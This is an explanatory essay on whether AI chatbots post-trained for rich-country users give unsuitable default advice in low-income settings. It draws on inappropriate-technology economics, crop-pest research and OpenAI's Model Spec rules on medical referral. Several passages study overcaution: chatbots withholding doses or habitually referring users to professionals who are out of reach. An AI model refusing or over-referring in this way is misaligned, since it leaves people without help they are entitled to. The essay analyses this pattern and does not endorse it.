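# How AI Models Tuned for Rich-Country Users Behave in Low-Income Settings

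## Inappropriate technology and how a model gets its habits

Economists use the term "inappropriate technology" for technology that suits the conditions where it was developed but is less productive where conditions differ. The mismatch is how much the two sets of conditions differ. They developed the idea by studying tractors, diesel engines and seeds. It may also apply to AI chatbots, because the company that trains a chatbot determines both its knowledge and its behavior, including which requests it refuses, what kind of advice it gives, and which services it treats as available to the user.

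Suppose, for example, that a parent tells a chatbot, in English, that a three-year-old has had a fever since last night. The chatbot replies that most childhood fevers come from viruses and pass in a few days. It gives a dose of paracetamol by weight, and tells the parent to ring the paediatrician's nurse line in the morning and to drive to an emergency department if the child becomes hard to wake. That is decent advice in Boston. But suppose the family lives in a village in Malawi, which the World Bank classes as a low-income country, with no car, no nurse line, and a three-hour walk to the nearest health centre. If the parent waits until the child is hard to wake, care is still three hours away. The reply also leaves out malaria, which is common in Malawi, can kill a small child quickly, and calls for a prompt test.

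The model may already have all this information. If asked about fever in a Malawian village, it may well mention malaria in the first line. The reply above is its default behaviour, which is what it does when nothing in the conversation or its instructions indicates where the user is or what the user has access to. Supplied context is information about the place, its guidelines or its resources, whether it comes from the user, a developer's instructions or a location signal. It matters a good deal how far supplied context can correct an unsuitable default.

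### What the economists say is mismatched

The best-known early version of the idea is Schumacher's *Small is Beautiful* (1973), which classified technologies by the cost of equipping one workplace. Schumacher symbolically called the indigenous technology of a typical poor country a $1 technology and that of rich countries a $1,000 technology. In a rich country, a workplace costs roughly what a worker earns in a year, so someone who saves a month's pay each year can buy one after twelve years. Where a workplace costs ten years' pay, it takes 120. Schumacher argued that equipment at that price cannot spread through ordinary growth, and that it destroys old workplaces much faster than it creates new ones. He wanted an "intermediate" $100 technology that would be far more productive than traditional methods, within reach of the more enterprising people in a district, and simple enough to repair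 on the spot.

Frances Stewart, a development economist who titled one chapter of *Technology and Underdevelopment* (1977) "Inappropriate Technology", extended the complaint from the machine to everything that comes with it. Stewart (1992) points out in *Technology Transfer for Development* that firms develop most technologies for their home market, so the technologies suit that market's conditions and come with products designed for high-income buyers. A poor country that imports the technique may not have the same inputs, experienced workers or infrastructure. Verhoogen (2022), in *Should “Appropriate Technology” Be Revived?*, describes as one of her lasting insights that a firm choosing a technique often chooses a product along with it, since higher-quality products typically need newer and more capital-intensive methods. This version of the complaint is the closest to the fever example,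 in which the parent wanted medical knowledge and got advice that required a nurse line and a car.

Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz made a narrower point in 1969. *Localized and Biased Technologies* (Acemoglu, 2014) explains that they thought it more plausible that a technical advance improves the technique in use, and perhaps similar ones, than that it raises output at every ratio of capital to labour, as economists then usually assumed. Better tractors, or satellite guidance for tractors, add little on a farm that has no tractor. *Technology Adoption, Adaptation and Growth* (Lahiri, Ding and Chinzara, 2018) quotes Atkinson and Stiglitz's claim that progress in advanced countries "will leave relatively unaffected the less capital-intensive techniques" that poorer countries would choose. On this account, the rich country's methods improve while the poor country's own methods stay the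 same, even if the imported technology works.

*Appropriate Technology and Growth* (Basu and Weil, 1998) turned that idea into a growth model in which each technology is specific to a particular combination of inputs. The mismatch is in capital per worker. As Lahiri and colleagues put it, a follower country gains from a leader's new technique only if its own capital intensity is close to the leader's. Improvements therefore spread slowly in the model, even though knowledge crosses borders instantly and adoption costs nothing. One hopeful implication is that countries with similar policies and other fundamentals eventually converge. As a country accumulates capital, it becomes able to benefit from techniques that did not fit it before.

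In the version by Acemoglu and Zilibotti, in *Productivity Differences* (2001), the scarce thing is skill, and firms choose the direction of progress on purpose. The model divides the world into a rich North and a poor South. Some machines work only with skilled workers and others only with unskilled ones, and companies in the North invent both. They can sell only in the North, because nobody enforces their patents in the South, where local producers copy the designs cheaply. It pays to invent for the larger group of customers. In the long run this gives

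N_H / N_L = Z × H_n / L_n

where N_H and N_L are the numbers of machine types for skilled and unskilled workers, H_n and L_n are the numbers of skilled and unskilled workers in the North, and Z is how much more productive a skilled worker is. In words: the mix of machines follows the mix of workers in the North. No quantity from the South appears in the equation.

A example with round numbers, based on the model's equation for output, illustrates how much this mismatch between machines and workforce reduces output. Each skilled worker counts as Z unskilled ones, and each group supplies half the North's labour, so fifty of a hundred machine types suit each group. If the North's output per unit of labour is 100, a southern country where skilled workers supply only a tenth of the labour gets 80 from the same machines. It would get 100 if ninety of the types suited unskilled work and ten suited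 skilled work. If the North becomes more skilled, and the split shifts to eighty types for skilled work and twenty for unskilled, the South's output falls to 50.

It is harder to say how much of the real gap between countries this explains. Acemoglu and Zilibotti describe how Cummins, an American engine maker, arranged in the early 1960s for one company in Japan and one in India to build the same truck engine. The Japanese plant soon matched American cost and quality. The Indian plant's costs were 3.5 to 4.1 times the American level, apparently because its workers lacked the technical skill to convert the drawings and specifications. Across poorer countries, output per worker averaged 21% of the American level. Acemoglu and Zilibotti's model, fitted to data on schooling and capital, predicted 28%, while a standard model without the mismatch predicted 41%. They also found, as their model implies,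 that poorer countries lagged furthest in the industries that use the least skill, though that test covered only eight such countries, none of them in Africa. Skill is hard to measure across countries, and the firmest evidence for the general idea comes from crop seeds, where Jacob Moscona and Karthik Sastry could count pests instead.

Economists have already applied the argument to AI. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026), in *Technology and Economic Development*, warn that models optimised for advanced economies, and meant to save on what is scarce there, may not suit developing economies and could widen the gap between the two. Acemoglu (2022) had gone further in *The New (More) Inappropriate Technology*, describing a risk that AI becomes the "mother of all inappropriate technologies". Both warnings are about production, specifically machines that replace labour in countries where labour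 is plentiful. The theory applies only by analogy to a chatbot's advice, such as sending a parent to a clinic that does not exist.

The analogy is good on incentives. A company that improves its model for the users it hears from and earns from has the same reason as the northern machine maker to neglect everyone else. The analogy is doubtful on how hard it is to adapt the technology. Stewart stresses that a country needs considerable technological effort of its own to absorb an imported technique, whereas a chatbot may change its answer when the user adds one sentence describing local conditions. If that sentence reliably works, the mismatch is superficial, and the remaining problem is that many users will not know to write it.

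### How post-training works

A developer first trains a large language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. This gives the model a great deal of knowledge but no consistent way of responding. Given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with three more questions, as a web page might. Post-training, the next stage, teaches the model how to answer, advise and refuse. The details of post-training differ between companies and change often.

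Developers usually start by training the model to imitate good answers to sample requests, which people write themselves or edit from another model's drafts. If the answers to medical questions tend to end by telling the user to see a doctor, the model learns to give that advice along with the medical content.

Next, raters compare pairs of replies that the model has written to the same request and pick the better one in each pair. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score replies. In the standard form, the chance that a rater prefers one reply to another depends only on the difference between their scores. The chance is 50% if the scores are equal and about 73% for a reply that scores one point higher. In the last step, called reinforcement learning, the main model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and the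 developer adjusts the main model to make high-scoring kinds of reply more likely.

Suppose raters compare the Boston reply to the fever question with one that gives danger signs, asks about malaria, and tells the parent to set out early because the walk is long. Raters who live near a clinic prefer the Boston reply 80% of the time, and raters who live far from one prefer the other reply 80% of the time. If 95 raters in 100 live near a clinic, the Boston reply wins 77% of the comparisons and so gets the higher score. These figures are made up, but the mechanism is real, and it can favour the majority more strongly than the one in Acemoglu and Zilibotti's equation, where a small group of unskilled workers in the North still gets a proportionate share of the machines. Reinforcement learning pushes towards whichever reply scores highest, so a preference expressed in 23% of choices may leave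 very little trace in what the model writes. Raters also judge the replies at a desk, and nobody involved in the training finds out whether the parent reached a health centre.

A model trained this way can still give different answers to different users. If the requests that raters see sometimes mention a village, a distance or a missing clinic, and the raters take those details into account, the reward model can learn to score the same reply high for one user and low for another. The model's default answers then still suit a user in Boston, but it adapts when someone tells it where it is being used. If hardly any requests in the training set mention such details, the model has far less to learn from.

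Developers also write behaviour rules for how the model should handle medical questions, dangerous requests, legal trouble and so on. Raters may use these as a marking guide. A developer can also have a model grade or rewrite replies according to the rules, which removes much of the human labour and applies the same few pages to millions of replies. A rule that encourages referral (advice to seek a human professional or service) will do so everywhere, unless its wording allows for places where that help isn't available.

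The last influence comes after training. An organisation that builds a service on a model, often not the company that trained it, writes instructions that the model receives before each conversation and that the user normally does not see. In these developer's instructions, the organisation can state that the users are health workers in rural Malawi, list the drugs and tests they carry, and attach the national treatment guidelines. The instructions do not change the underlying model, so a trial of such a service tests the model together with the context it was given. A good result is weak evidence of how well the same model would answer a parent without any developer's instructions. Nor do poor answers from the model without such instructions prove that a well-built service would fail.

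An answer that presumes a rich country does not necessarily result from post-training. The bulk text that a model is first trained on may contain many more pages about fever written for parents with a paediatrician than for parents without one. An unsuitable answer from a finished chatbot could come from either stage. To tell which, a researcher would have to put the same questions to the model before and after post-training, and outsiders can seldom do that with a commercial model.

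### Refusals, advice norms and assumed infrastructure

A refusal is a reply that withholds some or all of the help asked for. A chatbot that declines to give a dose and tells the user to ask a pharmacist has refused in part. The effect depends on what other help the user can get. The Boston parent can ask a pharmacist and loses a few minutes, but a parent who cannot reach one may have to guess the dose.

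Advice norms are habits in giving advice, such as sending people to a professional or recommending a test before treatment. They are often good, but each rests on a judgement about costs and delays, which vary from place to place. Testing before treating is sensible where results come back the same day, but much less clearly so where they take three weeks and the planting season lasts only two.

Assumed infrastructure means the services, goods and institutions that an answer takes for granted, such as a clinic, a hotline, a soil laboratory or a lawyer. It overlaps with advice norms, but the two can be separated. For example, advice to send a soil sample to a laboratory before buying fertiliser contains a norm (test first) and an assumption (there is a laboratory). Recommending a cheap kit that the farmer can use in the field would keep the norm without assuming a laboratory.

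Stewart (1987), in *Macro-Policies for Appropriate Technology in Developing Countries*, describes two ways of defining appropriate technology. One uses a list of traits: cheap, small, simple and made from local materials. The other uses results, so the appropriate technology is whichever does most for social welfare. The list is easier to apply, but a technology can have every trait on it and still be inferior. Similarly, the advice that requires the fewest local resources is not always the most suitable. A reply that leaves out the hospital because it is far away looks well adapted, but it could be fatal for a child with severe malaria. A better reply may be to say to leave for the hospital now and explain what to do on the way. Anyone who scores answers by counting references to clinics and laboratories is using the list of traits, and will mark down some advice that would have saved a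 life.

### Values and language

Complaints about AI in poorer countries often mix this problem with two others. The first is disagreement over values. People within and between countries disagree about how much say a grandmother should have in a child's treatment, or whether a land dispute belongs in court or with a village elder. A chatbot that offends someone's convictions by taking the wrong side of such a question has a different problem from one that recommends a service that does not exist. Moscona, Nunn and Robinson (2026), in *Searching for Fish in Trees (緣木求魚)?*, make a similar distinction for economic development as a whole, between what they call classical determinants, such as credit, geography and inputs into health and education, and non-classical ones, such as cultural values, norms, beliefs and identity.

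A rough way to tell whether an answer fails because of local conditions or the user's values is to imagine the Boston parent living in Malawi with the same convictions. If that parent would now want a different answer, the problem is the conditions. Some failures have both causes. Advice to "talk to a therapist" may fail because there is no therapist and also because the user's community deals with grief in another way. Economists don't always separate conditions from values either. Acemoglu and colleagues list culture, along with diseases and skill shortages, among the things that can make a technology inappropriate. The distinction is still useful for measurement, because a list of working clinics would fix a problem caused by conditions but not one caused by a difference in values.

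The other problem is that models do worse in languages with little text online, such as Chichewa, which is widely spoken in Malawi. A bad answer in Chichewa may come from the model's weak Chichewa, from unsuitable habits, or from both.

Language alone seems to reduce AI use. Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025), in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, used Microsoft's estimates of the share of working-age people who use AI in 147 countries and economies. The share was 9.9% where the dominant language has little digital text and 21.3% elsewhere, but the countries with lower use also tend to be poorer and less connected. After adjusting for income, electricity, internet access and age, Misra and colleagues estimated that 12.1% of working-age people in those countries would use AI if language were no obstacle, compared with the actual 10.0%. They describe this 2.1-point gap as a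 shortfall of about 20%, calculated relative to the actual share; relative to the expected share, it is about 17%. The uncertainty is wide, from 4% to 38% on their measure, and the range for the equivalent 2024 estimate included zero.

The estimate is what remains after the adjustments, so it may reflect other differences between those countries, possibly including advice that does not fit local conditions. Misra and colleagues plausibly attribute the remainder to language, but their data cannot rule out the alternative. The estimate also relies on a single label for each country. Malawi counts as a low-resource country, while Kenya and Nigeria count as high-resource ones, although many Kenyans and Nigerians speak languages with little text online.

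The cleanest way to avoid this difficulty is to keep the language fixed. A researcher can ask a model the fever question in the same English three times: once with no location, once with Boston in it, and once with a Malawian village and the three-hour walk. Differences between the replies then cannot come from how well the model handles Chichewa. However, the test covers only people who write to chatbots in English, who in rural Malawi are likely to be among the better educated and better off.

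## Crop varieties bred for rich countries' pests

Farming is a good place to measure the mismatch between a technology and the place where it is used, because a crop pest either lives in a country or doesn't. Moscona and Sastry (2025), in *Inappropriate Technology*, estimate that this mismatch explains 15 to 20% of the differences between countries in agricultural productivity. They don't study AI, but they check each step of their argument against data, from what researchers choose to work on to what farmers harvest, and a test of AI models can follow the same steps.

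The corn rootworm is nicknamed the "Billion-Dollar Bug" for the damage it does to maize in the United States. A large research industry works on resistance to it, and has produced genetically modified maize that poisons rootworms and spares other animals. In sub-Saharan Africa, farmers face the maize stalk borer, which destroys an estimated 10% of Kenya's maize every year. Moscona and Sastry (2022), in an earlier version of *Inappropriate Technology*, note that genetically modified varieties control the stalk borer less well. Rootworm-resistant maize will grow in Kenya, but it protects against an insect that isn't there. According to CGIAR, a network of agricultural research centres, the big biotechnology companies have not targeted pests like the stalk borer, and a newer type of maize, which uses RNA to switch off genes in the target insect, does not suit poorer regions either. These innovations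 therefore widen the gap between rich and poor farms.

### Counting pests and patents

Moscona and Sastry took their pest records from the Crop Protection Compendium, a database run by the agricultural research organisation CABI. CABI's experts review published studies and list which viruses, bacteria, fungi, insects and parasitic plants attack each crop, and in which countries. By one estimate, these pests and diseases cut world crop output by 50 to 80% a year. Pests and diseases are easier to work with than soil or rainfall because each one attacks particular crops in particular places, and inventors name them in patents.

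For each crop and each pair of countries, Moscona and Sastry compared the two lists of pests with a method that ecologists use to compare the species in two habitats. A simple index of this kind is

mismatch = 1 − (pests in both countries) / √(pests in country A × pests in country B)

If one country has 16 maize pests, another has 25, and 10 of them live in both, the mismatch is 1 − 10/20, or 0.5, where 20 is the geometric mean of 16 and 25. The mismatch is 0 if the lists are identical and 1 if they share no pests. The same two countries can have a low mismatch for wheat and a high one for maize, which is useful for working out cause.

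They then counted how many of the world's agricultural patents name each pest. Moscona (2023) reports in a presentation that a pest found in the United States is named in 57.2 patents on average, compared with 11.1 for a pest not found there. The relative gap is much wider for pests found in only one country. A pest found only in the United States is named in an average of 42.1 patents, compared with 1.9 for one found only in India and 1.0 for one found only in Brazil.

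Inventors mostly work on pests found in their own countries. On average, a country's inventors have 1.7 patents for each pest present there and 0.1 for each pest that is absent. Because more than half of private agricultural research takes place in North America, and most countries in sub-Saharan Africa have no private investment in it, this local focus biases research worldwide toward rich countries' pests.

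In Acemoglu and Zilibotti's model, companies invent for the customers who pay. Moscona and Sastry's explanation is slightly different, emphasising that local knowledge and nearby test fields make it easier to develop technology for one's own surroundings. Both explanations could apply to an AI company, which may earn little in Malawi and whose staff may know more about American clinics than Malawian ones, even if they would like to serve both. Acemoglu argues that new research tools such as genetic modification and big data make the problem worse, because companies can now aim their technology more precisely.

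### Seeds and harvests

To test whether mismatch stops seeds from spreading, Moscona and Sastry used records from the International Union for the Protection of New Varieties of Plants, which oversees breeders' legal rights over new varieties. Each variety has a unique identifier, so they could follow it from the country where it first appeared to every other country where someone registered it.

The statistical method tests whether, between the same two countries, fewer varieties move for the crops whose pests differ more. Varieties might also fail to spread because the destination is poor, is far away, or hardly grows the crop. The method therefore controls for anything specific to a crop in the country of origin, to a crop in the destination, or to the pair of countries, such as distance or a shared language.

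In the most conservative version of the analysis, pest differences reduce the transfer of crop varieties by 30% for the median crop and pair of countries. Nearly all of this reduction comes from pest differences with the few countries that breed the most varieties. Differences with a crop's top three breeding countries have an effect about 30 times the baseline estimate, while the effect for all other countries is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

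Harvests follow the same pattern. For each crop, Moscona and Sastry calculated how much a country's pests differ from those in the countries that do the most research on that crop. A one-standard-deviation increase in this difference (roughly the gap between an average case and a fairly unusual one) lowers the country's output of the crop by 0.43 standard deviations.

### Whether mismatch is the cause

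The estimate hardly changed when Moscona and Sastry adjusted for local ecological conditions. They did this because a place with unfamiliar pests may also have soil or a climate in which the crop would do badly wherever the research happened. They adjusted for the yield that an agronomic model from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization predicts from geography alone. They also used a statistical procedure to choose controls from a long list of ecological features, including the direct harm from each pest.

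Moscona and Sastry then repeated the analysis, replacing the research leaders with each other country in turn. The effects of mismatch with these countries, which do little research, centred on zero. If unusual pests were only a sign of difficult growing conditions, this mismatch should also have predicted low output. They also found effects of similar size to the original ones among states within India and within Brazil, where farmers share a national government and national markets.

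The most convincing evidence, though, comes from two periods when the research moved and the pests largely did not. During the Green Revolution of the 1960s and 1970s, a deliberate effort shifted breeding towards certain tropical regions. Crop output and the use of modern varieties then grew most in places whose pests resembled those near the new breeding centres. Since 1990, as American biotechnology has grown, output has risen more where pests resemble those in the United States. It is hard to think of a fixed feature of soil or climate that would explain both shifts.

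Many African countries are missing from the data on seed transfer because they have no legal protection for plant varieties, and these are among the places where the theory matters most. Moscona and Sastry partly filled this gap with separate data on new varieties introduced in sub-Saharan Africa and household surveys from eight African countries, both of which were consistent with the main results. The pest records may also be misleading, because scientists can record a pest only where someone has looked for it. A country with few plant pathologists may seem to have fewer pests, or more unusual ones, than it really does.

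The headline percentage is less certain than the findings about seeds and harvests because it also depends on an economic model of how farmers and prices would respond. Moscona and Sastry compared the real world with an imaginary one in which researchers know as much about neglected pests as about those in the leading countries, a comparison they call intentionally extreme. In the 2022 version, inappropriateness lowered average agricultural productivity worldwide by 58% and explained 15% of the gap between countries at the 75th and 25th percentiles of productivity. The 2025 version's estimate of 15 to 20% is close to that, which is mildly reassuring.

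A job-market paper summarised on the World Bank's Development Impact blog argues that mismatch also arises inside developing countries, when seed developers face so little competition that they can ignore how much farmers differ. A chatbot built in Nairobi could fail remote Kenyan farmers for the same reason.

### One default for two groups of users

A small example shows how the same thing could happen to a chatbot without anyone intending it. The numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose a developer has to choose a single default referral rate, meaning the share of answers that send the user to a professional. Users in rich settings get a weight of 0.9 and would be best served by a rate of 0.9. Users in poor settings get a weight of 0.1 and would be best served by a rate of 0.3, because professionals are far away or expensive and a fuller answer would often help them more. The developer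 wants to minimise the squared error, which counts a miss twice as large as four times as bad:

average loss = 0.9 × (r − 0.9)² + 0.1 × (r − 0.3)²

The best single rate, r, is the weighted average of the two ideals, 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84. The rich group's loss is 0.06², or 0.0036. The poor group's loss is 0.54², or about 0.29, 81 times as much.

The developer has little reason to take the poor group into account. If it ignored that group and set the rate at 0.9, the average loss would be 0.036. Including the group reduces the loss only to 0.032. The result also depends on the weights and on how far apart the two groups' needs are.

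| Assumptions | Default rate | Loss, rich group | Loss, poor group |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.84 | 0.0036 | 0.29 |
| Equal weights | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Weights of 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.894 | 0.00004 | 0.35 |
| Poor group's ideal rate is 0.6 instead of 0.3 | 0.87 | 0.0009 | 0.07 |

A weight of 0.1 may be too high or too low, depending on whom it represents. Less than 1% of ChatGPT use comes from low-income countries, according to the World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026), but many people in middle-income countries, and some in rich ones, also live far from a doctor or lawyer. Squared error gives the poor group more influence than the plain size of the error would. If the developer minimised the latter, the best rate would be 0.9 regardless of the minority's needs. That is closer to the fever example, where the reply most raters preferred scored higher.

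Now suppose the model learns the user's setting with probability s, and adapts fully when it does. The poor group's expected loss falls to

(1 − s) × 0.29

If the model learns the setting in 50% of conversations, the loss is about 0.15, and at 90% it is 0.03. The model would need to learn the setting in almost 99% of conversations to match the rich group's loss of 0.0036. But partial adaptation helps a lot. A model that moves only halfway from 0.84 to the ideal rate of 0.3 removes three-quarters of the loss, because larger errors count disproportionately.

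Users in poor settings who don't say where they are can end up worse off when others do. Suppose four in five users in poor settings say where they are, no one in a rich setting does, and the developer then retunes the default for everyone who didn't. These remaining users are richer on average, so the default rises to about 0.89, and the loss for each poor user who stayed silent rises from 0.29 to 0.34.

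A referral rate is a crude summary of good advice. A model could refer exactly 30% of users in a Malawian district and still refer the wrong people, keeping a child with severe malaria at home and sending one with a cold on a three-hour walk. The example captures the pull towards the majority but leaves out judgement about individual cases.

### Three predictions

Together, the crop evidence and the example suggest three predictions about AI models:

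1. A model's default behaviour will fit rich-country conditions better than poor-country ones.
2. The misfit will grow with the distance between the user's conditions and those of rich countries, even when the user writes fluent English.
3. Supplied context will shrink the misfit.

Any of these could be wrong. A model that sends people to a doctor too often in Malawi may do the same in Boston. If so, the problem is excessive caution, not a rich-country default. A test for that default therefore has to compare how well the same answer serves people in both places.

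The prediction about distance should hold within countries as well as between them. Someone in Lagos who lives ten minutes from a private hospital should get better-fitting answers than a farmer in a remote Nigerian village who writes English just as well. If both get equally good answers, and only people writing in Hausa or Yoruba get poor ones, the cause is more likely to be the model's weakness in those languages.

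The default may also be harder to correct with context than the formula above suggests. A model might learn that the family lives in a Malawian village and still tell the parent to call a nurse line, because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because training has made the habit hard to change. It might also overreact and stop mentioning hospitals to anyone who names a poor country.

### Telling the model where it is

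The strongest reason to doubt the analogy with crops is that people can adapt an AI model by describing the local setting to it, which may take only a sentence or a page. Breeding maize that resists the stalk borer takes years of crossing and field trials. If the model has already learned about malaria and long walks to a health centre, it can use that information immediately, and some evidence from clinics in Kenya and Rwanda suggests that this works. On this view, the mismatch in AI models is real but easy to fix, and the theory's more pessimistic conclusions don't apply to them.

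This is a good objection, but much of the context a model needs is more local than the name of a country. In an interview for OpenAI's *AI and the Next Development Leap* (2026), the economist Daniel Björkegren said that a model needs to understand local conditions as well as the local language. His examples were which illnesses are common in an area, what equipment a school might have, and what time the local market meets. Developers can train a model on the facts that stay the same, but it can use the ones that change only if someone records them digitally, and in many poor countries nobody has. For example, a location signal can show that a user is in Malawi, but not whether the nearest clinic has malaria tests this week.

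Context can't make up for missing knowledge, either. In an essay on the blog Under Development, Deena Mousa describes a dermatology app whose developers reported about 70% accuracy on their own data, which came largely from light-skinned patients. When researchers tested it on dark skin in Uganda, the right diagnosis was among its top five suggestions only 17% of the time. For fungal infections, the most common condition in the sample, it was never among them. Adding the patient's location to the input would not have enabled the app to recognise a fungal infection on dark skin. That required collecting more pictures, which is slow and expensive, much like breeding a new crop variety. The same lesson applies to chatbots, although this app recognises images.

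Someone also has to supply the context, and a health ministry or a charity is more likely to do so than a parent with a feverish child. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) similarly argues that poorer countries must adapt imported AI tools to local languages and institutions, but don't need to build enormous general-purpose models of their own.

### When mobile data is expensive

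Another objection is that a chatbot may fit poor countries better than whatever people would use instead. Björkegren studied about 500 teachers in Sierra Leone who sent more than 40,000 messages to a chatbot. Fab Inc had built it on OpenAI's models and made it available through WhatsApp. The teachers used it more than the web, although most of their questions were the sort people usually type into a search engine.

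Data costs seem to be part of the reason. The average web page took about 2.5 megabytes to load, most of it presumably layout, images and code, while an answer from the chatbot took a few kilobytes. OpenAI says the page used more than 700 times as much data. Before ChatGPT came out, loading a thousand pages in Sierra Leone cost about $3 in mobile data, and a thousand AI answers cost about $30, mostly for computing. Computing has since become so much cheaper that, in the latest update, an answer costs 98% less than a page. Users may save even more, because they pay for mobile data themselves, while whoever runs the service can pay for the computing.

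The saving matters where data is a serious expense. According to the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* data page, many households in low-income countries have to choose between a 5-gigabyte data package and essentials such as health care, education or clothing. Five gigabytes is enough to load about 2,000 of the web pages in Björkegren's study. The web also offered little local material. When the researchers entered the teachers' questions into Google's Sierra Leonean site, only about 2% of the results came from Sierra Leonean websites.

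A technology that rich-country companies developed mainly for rich-country users can be cheap to use in a poor country, much as Schumacher wanted, but its low cost doesn't make its advice suitable. In a blind comparison, 25 teachers recruited online from around the world rated the chatbot's answers as more relevant, helpful and correct than search results. These teachers could judge an explanation of fractions better than whether a lesson plan would work in a Sierra Leonean classroom. The study also did not measure the underlying model's default behaviour, because the chatbot's instructions included the fact that the teachers had few resources, though not the name of their country. Teachers can also ignore a bad suggestion more easily than a patient can ignore a wrong dose.

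### Missing complements

Mousa argues that AI will help poor countries less than rich ones, mainly because its usefulness depends on other things, which economists call complements. About 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity. About 13% of the region's population has no mobile broadband coverage, and another 60% has coverage but doesn't use it. For the poorest fifth, a basic device that can go online costs about 99% of a month's income, and even a chatbot that uses very little data can't help people who have no phone.

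Once a chatbot has answered, people still need other resources to benefit from the answer. With AI-assisted ultrasound, a midwife can now detect a high-risk pregnancy without a specialist, but the woman still needs to reach a place with a surgeon, blood and electricity in time. Similarly, farmers can stay poor even with seed suited to local pests. Mousa notes that the Green Revolution raised yields, but some smallholders' incomes rose only a little and unevenly, in large part because they lacked credit or a market for their surplus.

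Mismatched technology is only one reason a chatbot's advice can fail. If a chatbot recommends a surgeon who doesn't exist, the advice is unsuitable, and supplying local context might fix it. If the chatbot has been told that the nearest surgeon is a day away and advises a patient to leave now, the advice may be as good as possible, but the patient may still die because context cannot shorten the journey. Even in farming, where the evidence for mismatch is best, Moscona and Sastry estimate that it explains only 15 to 20% of the productivity differences between countries.

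Mousa doubts that people will invest in the electricity and phones AI needs just because AI becomes more useful. Several things are usually missing at once, so supplying one of them brings little reward, and electricity has been extremely useful for 140 years without reaching those 600 million people. This seems right as a warning about national prosperity, Mousa's main subject, but it is less convincing about individual questions, where information is sometimes what's missing. A parent who already has a phone, and who learns tonight that their child's fever could be malaria and needs testing, may set out at dawn instead of waiting another day.

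Missing complements also complicate any test of the three predictions. A researcher may find that context greatly improves the chatbot's answers but doesn't change recoveries or harvests, because the clinic had run out of drugs or the farmer couldn't afford fertiliser.

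## Published behaviour rules and the people who rate answers

Moscona and Sastry could trace crop research to rich countries' pests because inventors name the pests in their patents. AI companies publish nothing so detailed about post-training. But some publish the rules they train their models to follow, and a few papers describe who supplied the sample answers and ratings. If post-training creates a rich-country default, these rules and papers should contain some evidence of it.

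The published rules support two opposite readings because they favour referring users to professionals, which suits places with plenty of them, but also call for answers that fit the user's circumstances.

### OpenAI's rule on licensed advice

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is the company's public rulebook for its models. Under the 27 October 2025 version, a model answering legal, medical or financial questions should inform the user "without providing definitive advice that would be best given by a licensed professional". It should also add a short disclaimer, recommend licensed help "when appropriate", or do both.

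The rule is milder than it sounds, since it allows some advice and forbids a bare refusal. In one example, a user gets dizzy and can't see after standing up too quickly. OpenAI approves an answer in which the model explains that a sudden drop in blood pressure is a typical cause, suggests standing up slowly, and recommends a doctor if the dizziness is sudden, frequent or severe. It rejects an answer that simply gives the user a diagnosis. It also rejects a reply to a question about buying shares in which the model says that it isn't a licensed adviser and offers hardly anything else.

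A dizzy user in a Malawian village loses little under this rule, because standing up slowly works anywhere and a doctor in Boston couldn't make a firm diagnosis from one sentence either. The rule could do more harm to the parent of the feverish child, who might have malaria tablets left over from an older child's illness and ask whether to give them tonight. A professional would answer that best. If the model doesn't answer, a parent in Boston can phone a nurse, but the parent in the village may have to guess. The rule has no separate provision for users who can't reach a professional, so the model's answer depends on how it interprets "when appropriate" and "definitive".

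Whether a rule can be switched off also depends on who asks. OpenAI gives each instruction in the Model Spec a level of authority, from strongest to weakest: root, system, developer, user or guideline. The licensed-advice rule is at the developer level, so an organisation that builds a service on the model can switch it off, but a parent typing into ChatGPT cannot. The parent can still mention the three-hour walk, which bears on whether a referral is appropriate, and a model that follows the rule sensibly would take it into account. But the limit on definitive advice stays in place. Oddly, the mental health rule, under which the model should avoid diagnoses and specific medication, is only at the user level, so a user can explicitly override it.

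The document also says that, in ChatGPT and its other consumer products, OpenAI does not let "localization" override anything above the guideline level, except to comply with the law. Read literally, this means that a user being in Malawi is no reason to drop the licensed-advice rule. OpenAI probably had a different purpose in mind, such as preventing a national version of ChatGPT from being less honest than the others, because the sentence comes right after commitments to transparency and to "trustworthy safety-critical information". Still, any adaptation to local conditions has to stay within the rule.

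OpenAI's system level exists partly so that the company can set different rules by age, and its *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) added principles for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI could write similar principles for people who can't reach a professional. These would be harder to apply because access, unlike age, can be partial. A user may be able to reach a pharmacist but not a surgeon, or a clinic only on Tuesdays.

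OpenAI's examples are more American than its rules. The approved answer about shares recommends index funds and a licensed financial professional. OpenAI wants crisis resources "ideally tailored to the user's location", but the numbers in its examples are American, though one of those examples describes the user as being in the United States. One example does concern places where people have limited access to formal courts. A user asks what a jirga is, and the approved answer describes these Afghan and Pakistani councils of elders as valued in such places. OpenAI rejects an answer saying that modern courts should probably replace them. But the user asks only about jirgas, not how to settle a land dispute without a court, so a model could learn to describe such places respectfully and still tell people who live there to hire a lawyer.

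### The 2026 rewrite

OpenAI reorganised its rulebook, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the change, says that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. These could include a parent asking for help when they can't reach a doctor.

Care, one of the five values in the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec, includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). These two aims can conflict. A Boston paediatrician's professional norm may be to examine a child before advising on drugs, which is a good norm when the parent can bring the child in that afternoon. Health workers in a rural district may follow national guidelines written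 for places where no doctor is available. The model has to work out whose norms are "relevant".

The most promising change concerns context. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found several new pages on it. Under the new text, the model should use what it knows about the user without overgeneralising, and if a request is ambiguous, it should cover the likely meanings where it can. This could improve the answer to the fever question even when the parent doesn't mention a location. The model could add that a child with a fever needs a malaria test promptly if the family lives where malaria is common, and that a family far from a clinic should leave early. The Boston parent would have to read two extra sentences. A written answer can give different advice for different circumstances, whereas the developer in the earlier referral-rate example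 had to choose one number for everyone.

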